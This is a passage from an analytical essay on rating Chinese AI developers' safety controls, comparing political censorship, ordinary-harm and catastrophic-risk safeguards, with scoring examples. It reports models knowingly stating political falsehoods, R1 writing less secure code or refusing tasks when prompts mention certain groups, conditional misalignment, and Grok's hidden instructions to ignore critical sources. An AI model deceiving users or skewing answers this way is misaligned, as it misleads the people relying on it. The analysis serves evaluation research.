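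A partial solution is to credit ordinary-harm controls on the same terms for every company and leave political controls unscored. The rater tests every company with the same prompts, in the same languages and through the same kind of access. Marks depend on how well a control works, whether or not the law requires it, so a Chinese company's compulsory self-harm safeguard earns the same mark as an American company's voluntary one if they perform equally well. Catastrophic-risk controls are scored on separate criteria, which are also the same for every company.

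The rater would still publish the results on political controls in an unscored note, so readers could decide whether to use them. The note should identify weak evidence. For example, in the study by Liu and colleagues, two AI reviewers classified the Chinese-language answers, and the researchers still describe that part as preliminary. They also note that their comparison of Chinese and American models is observational, so it can't prove that a model's country of origin caused the difference.

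Some people would still object that voluntary safety work deserves more credit than compliance. Initiative belongs under governance, where a rubric can credit it without treating compulsory safeguards as less protective of users. The objection from critics of censorship is harder to answer, because under this rule a company could censor heavily and keep a high score. An unscored note about the censorship would have little effect on readers who see only the final grade.

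The rule also takes more work than crediting all content controls or excluding them all. Rumours, extremism and "social stability" can each cover several kinds of content, so a rater has to sort individual items using the paired tests and other questions described earlier.

### Rumours, extremism and social stability

The table illustrates how the partial rule would divide four difficult subjects. A real rating would depend on what a company's controls block.

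| Subject | Can earn credit | Stays unscored |
|---|---|---|
| Rumours | Blocking fake videos of real people or false disaster warnings | Blocking accurate reports that officials call rumours |
| Extremism | Blocking recruitment material for violent groups or instructions for weapons | Blocking academic research on ethnic policy |
| Social stability | Blocking calls for violence or false reports meant to start a bank run | Blocking help with a peaceful protest |
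| Real-name registration | Measured reductions in fraud or impersonation | Tracing the authors of political speech |

Controls on rumours are hard to rate because officials may decide what counts as a rumour. Chen warned that hostile forces could use AI to fabricate political rumours, and that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. Almost any government would share that concern. A control that stops an image generator from faking a president's speech can earn credit if it protects foreign leaders and ordinary people equally well. If the same company's chatbot refuses to summarise an accurate foreign news report about a Chinese leader, then whatever the company calls that control, it is political.

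A rater can't check some claims, such as a report that a leader is ill when only the government knows the truth. The rater then can't tell whether blocking the report prevents a falsehood or hides a fact, and so leaves such blocking unscored. China's 2022 rules on synthetic media ban "fake news" without resolving this problem, and Sheehan describes their censorship requirements as vague.

Controls on extremism fall into all three classes. Instructions for making a biological weapon belong under catastrophic risk even if the person asking is a terrorist. Recruitment videos for violent groups are an ordinary harm. Research on Uyghur culture is neither, although academic research is listed under extremism in some Chinese test questions. A company that reports one refusal rate for "extremism" therefore hasn't given a rater enough information to award any credit.

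Social stability is the hardest of these subjects because it describes a possible consequence, not a kind of content. The 2022 synthetic media rules forbid material that would "disturb economic and social order", which could mean a faked earthquake warning or an accurate account of a strike. Sacks mentions taxi drivers in Wuhan whose protests over Baidu's driverless taxis drew the attention of China's leaders. Suppose one of those drivers asked a chatbot for a leaflet announcing a peaceful demonstration. A refusal would spare the authorities the inconvenience of a protest that most democracies allow, so it would not be scored. If the driver asked how to disable the cars' brakes, a refusal would protect passengers and earn credit.

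The same rules require people who use synthetic media tools to register under their real names. Registration can help police find someone who used a cloned voice to defraud a pensioner or someone who mocked an official, but it doesn't block anything, so a rater who classifies controls by what they block can't classify it. The requirement should stay unscored unless the company can show that it reduced fraud.

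## Arguments and evidence for counting censorship against a developer

Critics who want a company to lose marks for its political controls argue that these controls restrict users' rights, make models give false answers, and damage work unrelated to Chinese politics. Which developers lose marks depends on the argument used. For example, a model that openly declines to discuss Tiananmen would lose marks for restricting access to information but not for dishonesty, because it doesn't mislead anyone.

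### Users' rights and access to information

*The party's AI* (2025) sets out the rights argument. The report, by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank, and the Human Rights Foundation, describes how the Chinese authorities use language models to automate censorship, extend surveillance and suppress dissent early. In an article on Open Forum, three of its analysts argue that Silicon Valley's idea of AI safety covers a chatbot that encourages self-harm but leaves out abuse by governments. They want human rights and civil liberties to be a key element of AI safety.

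Much of ASPI's evidence is about the state's use of AI in policing, courts, prisons and the monitoring of Uyghur and Tibetan speech. A rater can hold a developer responsible for those uses only if the developer built or sold the systems. ASPI's proposals on chatbots are narrower. It wants governments to stop buying "opaque or politically filtered models", require companies to disclose hidden filters, and ban undisclosed political censorship. Because the proposals stress disclosure, a rater who followed them would penalise a secret blocklist more heavily than a published one.

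Pan and Xu argue in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that censorship does more harm to people who know less about politics, because they ask sensitive questions to learn basic facts, while better-informed people often ask only to test the system. Censorship can also affect ordinary questions. DeepSeek refused to give the two researchers travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

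Users in democracies can ask another chatbot the same question, but users in China have fewer alternatives because the government began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. Censorship therefore probably causes the greatest loss of information inside China, where developers have the least legal freedom not to censor.

### False answers

Users can at least tell from a refusal that the chatbot has withheld something, but a false answer gives them no such warning. The honesty argument applies to models that deny or distort facts they can state correctly in other circumstances.

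Pan and Xu published the main peer-reviewed comparison in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. The questions covered events censored on social media, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages blocked by the government. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese. An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested.

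| Model | Version tested | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 2023 | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu) | 2023 | 10% | 8% |
| American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0–3% | 6–10% (GPT models only) |

The two groups differ clearly in refusal rates but not in inaccuracy rates. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were inaccurate about as often as the GPT models, and only DeepSeek was clearly worse. The inaccuracy measure is also less reliable, matching human judgments 83% of the time, compared with over 90% for the refusal measure.

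Pan and Xu considered whether the gap between Chinese and American models came from Chinese training data or commercial priorities instead of regulation. The Chinese models refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions, and switching from Chinese to English changed the results less than switching from a Chinese to an American model. Both findings suggest deliberate restriction, but the researchers caution that their study can't prove regulation caused the gap. Three of the four Chinese models also date from 2023.

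In one inaccurate answer, a model disputed that the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng was an activist. Another model described Chinese internet controls without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. A third described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. This last answer could be an ordinary error by a model trained on little text about Liu, so a false answer alone doesn't show that a developer trained its model to mislead.

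*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) provides better evidence on that point. The researchers asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models about subjects such as Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often stated falsehoods but sometimes answered the same questions correctly. When asked to judge its own earlier answers, a model identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did, so ignorance can't explain this pattern.

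The study doesn't show how often Qwen3 misleads people. The researchers generated 960 questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, kept the 100 that one of the Qwen3 models had answered least accurately, and used 90 of them for the main test. They took their reference facts from an American model, GPT-4.1 mini, and checked them with another, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The check would have missed any error the two models shared.

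Qwen3 also treated China differently from other countries. The China Media Project examined the model's internal alignment instructions for different questions, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an article from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS). For questions about China, the instructions included keeping the answer positive and avoiding criticism. For questions about the United States, Kenya and Belgium, they called for a neutral and objective answer.

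Honesty also matters for catastrophic risk because testers rely partly on what a model tells them. TC260 lists models that deceive testers among its inherent risks. But Casademunt and colleagues tested models only on political topics. A rater who lowered a company's catastrophic-risk grade on this evidence would be assuming that training a model to state falsehoods about Tiananmen makes it more likely to hide its hacking ability.

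### The American government's narrative tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the unit of the American standards agency NIST that tests AI models. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship".

CAISI asks models politically sensitive questions and scores them by the average share of listed official Chinese talking points that their answers agree with. A score of 12% doesn't mean that 12% of the answers were propaganda, although TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* presents the 2025 figures as shares of answers.

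| Evaluation | Model | Languages of the narrative test | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | English and Chinese | 5% in English, 12% in Chinese; American models 2–3% |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic | About 7% in English and 26% in Chinese; very low in Spanish and Arabic |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | None published | Capabilities and cost only |
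| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | None published | Capabilities, agent security and safeguards only |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | None published | Cyber capabilities only |

The September evaluation covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones. CAISI's headline finding was that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading official Chinese narratives as the American ones. For V3.1 in English, the gap was two or three percentage points. The December scores aren't comparable with the September ones because CAISI added questions and talking points.

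In September CAISI reported separately on how easily attackers could hijack agents built on DeepSeek's models, how easily users could jailbreak the models, and how often the models repeated official narratives. In its summary it combined these findings and warned that "security shortcomings and censorship" might pose risks to application developers, consumers and national security. A rater can use the separate scores and ignore the combined warning. CAISI released the results with a statement from the commerce secretary that "American AI dominates", so it is useful that Pan and Xu independently found high rates of refusal and inaccuracy in a DeepSeek model.

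Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that monitors the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary in August that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship, and asked whether the tests would continue (Khanna 2026). An article in Just Security claims that CAISI has found closer alignment with the party in every new Chinese model. The December results don't fit that claim, since Kimi K2 Thinking was no more censored than the older R1-0528.

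A rater who wants to penalise a 2026 model for repeating official narratives therefore needs new tests. Applying a 2025 score to DeepSeek V4 Pro would assume the company had changed nothing between versions.

### Damage beyond Chinese politics

The argument about wider damage could persuade a rater who thinks political speech has no place in a safety rating. If training a model to avoid certain subjects makes it worse at ordinary work, the rater can score that damage like any other fault.

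CEIAS tested how Chinese models answer questions about other countries. In April 2026 its researcher sent four models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, on subjects from cuisine to political opposition. Anthropic's Claude then scored how far material about China had displaced material about the country in question. When asked how Australia views the current international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but soon turned to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party.

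The table shows how often such material substantially displaced the answer on the ten worst-affected topics. It leaves out questions about Taiwan, which all four models handled much worse.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

Over all 40 topics, the figure in English was about 10%, and questions about food, geography and most economic subjects caused no trouble. The test was also fairly rough, since it used one AI judge and asked each question once. The researcher reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to different hosts, so a host's own instructions may have caused some of the diversions.

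CEIAS found that the topic of a question triggered these answers, regardless of the country it was about. The paired test described earlier changes only the country, so it could miss a model that gives Beijing's position in answer to questions about both Estonia and Kenya. A rater also needs to check whether the answer is about the country in the question.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek's code

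The most striking claim of damage concerns computer code. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an experiment on DeepSeek-R1 by CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company. The researchers ran the downloaded model themselves, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not affect the results.

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. It added irrelevant details to the model's standing instructions, for example that the model was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of these instructions, including one with no added details, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). CrowdStrike compared these grades with a person's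 on 85 samples and found that the grading model identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time.

R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time when the instructions had no added details, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. The researchers also found that R1's code was significantly less secure when the instructions mentioned Falun Gong or Uyghurs.

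Each version of the instructions produced only 250 answers, so the Tibet result amounts to about 20 more vulnerable answers than the baseline rate would give. With 121 versions, chance alone would probably produce a few five-point gaps, although an eight-point gap would be rarer. CrowdStrike doesn't report correcting for the number of comparisons. It also tested the phrase "run by the Islamic State" but gives no separate rate for it. That rate would help show whether R1 reacts to Chinese politics or to any group associated with danger.

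R1's refusals are easier to interpret. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 often planned the whole task in its written reasoning and then replied only that it couldn't help. Since CrowdStrike had added no filter, the refusals must have come from the model itself. A rater can treat them as discrimination based on a customer's beliefs, which the Chinese national standard itself lists as a risk.

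An attempt to repeat the code experiment found no noticeable effect. *gersonkroiz's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, describes testing two of the triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each. But with only 100 answers per trigger, the test could easily have missed an eight-point effect, and the post acknowledges that the testers had no security background and lacked some details of CrowdStrike's method. Someone who examined the data in the thread concluded that R1 wrote insecure code about 85% of the time even without triggers. CrowdStrike's figure was 19%, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the tasks and on how strictly the judge grades the answers.

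CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write bad code. It suggests emergent misalignment, in which training for one purpose causes bad behaviour elsewhere. On this account, R1 learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative and then performed worse when they appeared in a prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that a related effect is possible. After training on a mixture of insecure code and harmless examples, models including DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved well in standard tests but gave harmful answers in coding contexts. Nobody has shown that political training can lead to insecure code, as CrowdStrike's explanation requires.

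Other explanations remain possible. The training data may contain worse code alongside these names, the added details may distract the model, or the judge may grade code for some groups more harshly. Until someone repeats the experiment with a larger sample and an independent check of the grades, a rater should treat the code result as a reason to test a model, not to lower its grade.

### The law leaves firms no choice

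Penalizing a company for censorship that Chinese law requires is hard to justify if the grade measures blame, but easier to justify if it measures what happens to users. A rater who gives credit for a legally required self-harm filter because it protects people can't consistently excuse a political filter because the law requires it.

The law also doesn't explain the differences between companies. In the CEIAS Mandarin test, Kimi diverted 83% of its answers on the most sensitive topics and Qwen about 14%. Part of the gap could come from the services hosting the models, but Frank also found large differences among Chinese models.

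Companies may also refuse more than the state requires. Liu and colleagues asked four Chinese models to classify political requests instead of answering them. The three that never refused this task recognised that 95.2% of the purely critical requests didn't organise anybody. Yet the four models together had refused 42% of such requests in the English experiment. An inability to tell criticism from mobilisation therefore doesn't explain the refusals. The researchers suggest that developers refuse too much because allowing forbidden material is riskier for them than blocking lawful material, but they couldn't test this explanation. The CAC doesn't publish its tests, so outsiders can't tell how much of the refusal is compulsory.

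### Users can retrain open weights

Another reply is that anyone who dislikes a model's politics can download its weights and change them. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a test of part of this claim by CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco. CTGT trained a smaller model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two using 152 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair about China. The DeepSeek model responded that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the smaller model described "internment-type facilities". The censorship had not carried over, but CTGT tested only one pair of models and didn't establish why.

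According to *Six misconceptions about large language models*, some altered copies of R1 answer political questions without refusing and keep most of their other abilities. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1 with a group of mostly Western models on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China. R1's answers differed markedly from theirs, but those of a version hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. On American politics, both versions of R1 answered much like the other models.

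Removing the censorship completely is harder. Casademunt and colleagues tried many ways to get truthful answers from Qwen3, but none eliminated the false ones. Most people who use a chatbot or an application built on open weights also can't retrain the model, and they may not know which model they are using.

If a rater ignores censorship in open models because users can remove it, the same reasoning would deny Chinese developers credit for models that refuse to help with weapons. Users can also remove an open model's refusals of dangerous requests, as CAISI notes in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). A rater can avoid this problem by grading every open model as published and reporting separately how easily users can change it.

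### A test of consistency

Governments outside China make ideological demands too. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It named diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models shouldn't favour. Unlike the Chinese rules, the order covers government purchases rather than public chatbots, and it lets vendors meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as system prompts. But a government still decides what counts as neutral, and companies that want federal contracts have a financial reason to accept its definition.

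A company's owner can also influence its chatbot's answers. In February 2025, users found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had hidden instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction.

These cases suggest that any rubric that penalises censorship must penalise every firm that distorts answers for a government or an owner, wherever the firm is based. A rater would ask every model matching questions about several governments and about the company's own owner, in the main languages of its users, and deduct the same number of marks for the same amount of distortion. Chinese models wouldn't be the only ones at risk of losing marks. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* reports very high refusal rates for the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT on questions asked in Russian about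 political figures.

American models pose a harder problem, because some repeat Chinese positions without apparently being told to. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a paper in *Nature*, links this to state media in training data and finds that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, a peer-reviewed study, found signs of censorship bias in every model it tested. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's AI incident database, *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), describes models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that often refused to criticise Xi Jinping but readily criticised democratic leaders.

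If the penalty is for harm to users, these American developers should lose marks, because inherited bias leaves users no better informed than deliberate bias does. If it is for a company's dishonesty, the rater needs evidence that the company chose the distortion or knew about it and left it in place. The same standard applies to Chinese developers, whose models may also have absorbed official positions from their training data.

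The executive order alone is not evidence that any company has distorted its answers. But a company that changed its public model's factual answers to keep a federal contract should lose as many marks as a Chinese company that did the same to pass a filing.

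## Scoring two developers under each rule

How a rater treats political controls can decide which of two companies ranks higher. The example below uses two invented companies, Developer A and Developer B, with invented scores from 0 to 1 for each class of control.

Developer A runs a public chatbot in China. It scores 0.8 for ordinary-harm controls, 0.9 for political controls and 0.2 for catastrophic-risk controls. Developer B publishes open weights and runs no public service in mainland China, so it can probably lawfully omit political controls. Its scores, in the same order, are 0.7, 0 and 0.5. The political score measures how thoroughly a model restricts political speech, not whether the restriction is good.

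| Rule | Calculation for A | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit all three classes equally | (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.2) / 3 | 0.63 | 0.40 | A by 0.23 |
| Leave political controls out | (0.8 + 0.2) / 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | B by 0.10 |
| Leave them out and deduct a tenth of the political score | 0.50 − 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.60 | B by 0.19 |
| Score only catastrophic-risk controls | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | B by 0.30 |

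If political controls earn full credit, A would lead 0.57 to 0.40 even with no catastrophic-risk controls. The deduction doesn't change the order of these two companies, because A already trails when its political controls earn nothing. It could still move A below other developers. A third developer that scored 0.45 with no political controls would rank below A under the second rule and above it under the third.

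### The weight at which the ranking reverses

A rater can also give political controls a small weight. Suppose that the other two classes each have a weight of 1 and political controls have a weight of w. The scores are then:

A = (0.8 + 0.9w + 0.2) / (2 + w)

B = (0.7 + 0.5) / (2 + w)

The denominators are the same, so the companies tie when 1.0 + 0.9w = 1.2, or when w is about 0.22. At that point political controls carry a tenth of the total weight. B leads when w is lower, and A leads when it is higher.

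A rater can give political controls enough weight to reverse the ranking without listing them in the rubric. Suppose the rubric has two headings, content safety and catastrophic risk, each worth half the total, and the content score comes from a single test. If a quarter of the test's questions are political, A scores 0.825 for content safety and B scores 0.525. Averaging these with their catastrophic-risk scores gives both companies about 0.51.

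The question counts in the Chinese national standard can put the political share on either side of that line. The three explicitly political risks account for 13% of the minimum test questions the standard assigns to particular risks. With that share, B would lead by 0.55 to 0.51. Adding the three risks that can serve either purpose, such as false information, raises the share to 27%, and A would lead by 0.513 to 0.507. The ranking therefore depends on how the rater classifies those three risks. A benchmark such as AIR-Bench, with under 4% of its categories in the Chinese political group, would leave B well ahead.

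### Reporting the classes separately

A rater can avoid choosing a weight by publishing the three scores without a total.

| Class of control | Developer A | Developer B | What a higher figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harm | 0.8 | 0.7 | Better protection against harms such as fraud and self-harm |
| Political | 0.9 | 0 | More restriction of political speech |
| Catastrophic risk | 0.2 | 0.5 | More done to limit help with mass harm |

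The table shows that A is slightly better at preventing everyday harms but much worse on catastrophic risk. A school choosing a chatbot might care most about the top row, while an official worried about biological weapons might care most about the bottom row. People who disagree about censorship can use the same table.

Without a single total, readers lose a quick answer to which company is safer. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices that compare countries, says that a single total is easier to interpret than many separate figures and helps draw public attention. It also warns that a total can hide serious failings and that the choice of weights can become a political dispute. Saisana and Tarantola (2002) recommend using a total together with its components. The AI Safety Index does so, but it has no row for political controls.

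If a rater leaves out the total, a journalist can still average the three rows, which would bring back A's lead of 0.63 to 0.40. The rater can make this harder by reporting political controls in different units from the 0-to-1 scale, for example "refused 90% of lawful political requests".

A rater could also keep a total but limit how far a strong class can make up for a weak one. The OECD's handbook covers geometric averaging, which multiplies the scores and takes a root. On ordinary-harm and catastrophic-risk controls alone, A would get 0.40 and B 0.59, nearly doubling B's lead. If the rater included political controls, B's total would be zero because it has none.

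### A procedure for a real rating

The rater should write the rule before looking at the evidence. A rater who has already seen A's and B's scores can choose the winner by setting the political weight at 0.20 or 0.25, and either weight would look reasonable in a methods section. The rule should specify which classes count, their weights, which products and languages to test, how to treat missing evidence, and a cutoff date. If the rater later changes the rule, the published rating should include the results under both versions.

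The rule also needs anchors, which are descriptions of what earns each score. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) use them in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* to compare the AI policies of seven countries and the European Union. They tie each score to the legal provision that supports it and record how they searched, what they couldn't find and when they stopped looking. For a company's catastrophic-risk controls, a rater might give 0.2 for claiming a safeguard without providing results, 0.5 for publishing results on one danger, and 1 for results on several dangers, checked by an outside tester.

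The next step is to record each control separately, with its class, evidence and legal status. The class comes from the sorting questions described earlier. The table shows one invented control from each class for Developer A.

| Control | Where it acts | Class | Evidence | Legal status | First scores | Agreed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm filter | App | Ordinary harm | Raters' own tests in English and Chinese | Compulsory for the app | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 |
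| Refusals about protests | Weights | Political | Identical requests set in several countries | Compulsory for the app, apparently not for downloads | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Removal of pathogen research from training data | Weights | Catastrophic risk | Company statement without results | Voluntary | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.2 |

The raters disagreed about the last control because one of them accepted the company's statement as a result. The anchor settled the matter.

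#### Marking what the law compels

Whether the law requires a piece of safety work doesn't change its score. The rater still has to record it for every company, wherever it is based, so that readers who value initiative can pick out the voluntary work. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. New York and Illinois have passed similar provisions. An American company's published risk assessment may therefore be as compulsory as a Chinese company's content test. The Future of Life Institute matched these state laws to its indicators in the summer 2026 index, as background for its reviewers.

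A legal duty also doesn't prove that a company complies. Prabhakar and colleagues separate a rule's legal force from its content because a detailed recommendation and an enforceable duty can describe the same conduct. A company rating needs a further column for whether anyone checked the company's compliance.

#### Using two raters

Two people should score every control without seeing each other's answers, and at least one should read Chinese. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), raters scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, with a source and a quotation to justify each score. They initially agreed on 363 of 480 scores (75.6%) and settled the rest by discussion. They traced much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments and to differences in how much detail companies published. Both problems are at least as serious when scoring controls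 under a heading such as "social stability".

Raters should calculate their agreement before discussing the scores, and correct it for chance. If two raters each answered "no" to 80% of the questions at random, they would agree 68% of the time. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) recommends statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha, which makes this correction. How often its own raters agreed is unknown because the team didn't keep their individual scores.

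#### Recording missing evidence

A rating should record "not found" separately from zero. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found a safety framework for only one of five agents from companies incorporated in China, but cautioned that the others may not document their compliance publicly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reported no known outside testing of Chinese systems before release, and listed legal barriers, language and geopolitical mistrust as obstacles for foreign auditors. ChinAI notes that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology anonymised most of its test results, so a rater can't use those results to score a particular developer.

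A rater can show the effect of missing evidence as a range. If nothing were known about A's catastrophic-risk controls, its score excluding political controls could be from 0.40 to 0.90. B would keep its lead only if A's true catastrophic-risk score were below 0.4. A reader can then judge whether that is likely for a company that publishes nothing.

#### Publishing under more than one rule

The final report should give the result under the chosen rule and at least one alternative, along with the weight at which the ranking changes. For the invented companies, one sentence is enough to report that B ranks first unless political controls make up more than a tenth of the total weight.

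Real rankings can also reverse when the rubric changes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria and gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, another rating, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Neither result is necessarily wrong, since other assessments, according to the paper, also cover things such as safety research and the documents that accompany a model.

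### Common mistakes

Several mistakes leave traces that a reader can find in a published rating.

| Mistake | How it shows in the scores |
|---|---|
| Treating refusals as catastrophic-risk practice | A high refusal score beside no dangerous-capability tests |
| Rewarding a model for refusing everything | A high refusal score beside a low score on harmless requests |
| Giving political controls a hidden weight | A "content safety" score with no breakdown by class |
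| Treating missing evidence as failure | The same zeros for every company that publishes little |
| Treating a capability result as a safeguard | A hacking or biology score with no threshold or decision attached |
| Combining different models or products | Several version numbers under one company's grade |
| Letting an opinion on one class affect the others | Scores for unrelated classes that rise and fall together |
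| Crediting legal duties in one country only | Marks for compliance, without test results, for companies from that country |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations, so they are reasons to look more closely. Z.ai's entries in the AI Safety Index show how to read the first one. The company's model had the highest AIR-Bench score. Under biological and chemical risk, the institute's grading sheet records that Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final safety evaluations, but gives no details of those evaluations. Risk Assessment has its own grade, so the refusal score could not make up for this gap. Averaging the two results under one "safety" heading would have hidden it.

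The institute also treats a capability result correctly in the sheet. GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a public test of whether AI can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software, and the institute notes that Z.ai did not present this as a risk assessment. A careless rater might have counted it as a dangerous-capability test, or even read a higher score as better safety. The result would be evidence of catastrophic-risk practice if Z.ai had said what score would make it add safeguards or delay a release.

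A weakness of the same index is that it mixes model versions. Its sheets assess GLM 5 and Qwen 3.5 Max under Risk Assessment, but the refusal benchmarks used GLM 5.1 and a preview of Qwen3.6 Max. This isn't limited to Chinese companies, since xAI's entries cover Grok 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3. Mixing versions may do little harm when a grade describes a company's general habits, but it matters more when the grade covers a particular safeguard, because a company can add or remove a filter between versions.

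Open weights make the same problem worse for Alibaba. According to the institute, the company keeps the weights of its most capable Qwen models private but publishes those of others, including models in the Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 series. A refusal score for a private model is little guide to what someone can do with a downloaded one, so a rater should list them in separate rows.

The sign of a halo effect, in which one strong impression influences every other judgement, is the hardest to interpret. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* treats very high consistency across unrelated dimensions as a warning. In a rating of Chinese developers, a reviewer who dislikes censorship might mark down a company's weapons tests as well. But a company that is careless about everything would produce the same pattern. A rater can check by having a second person score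 the evidence on weapons tests with the company's name and political results removed.
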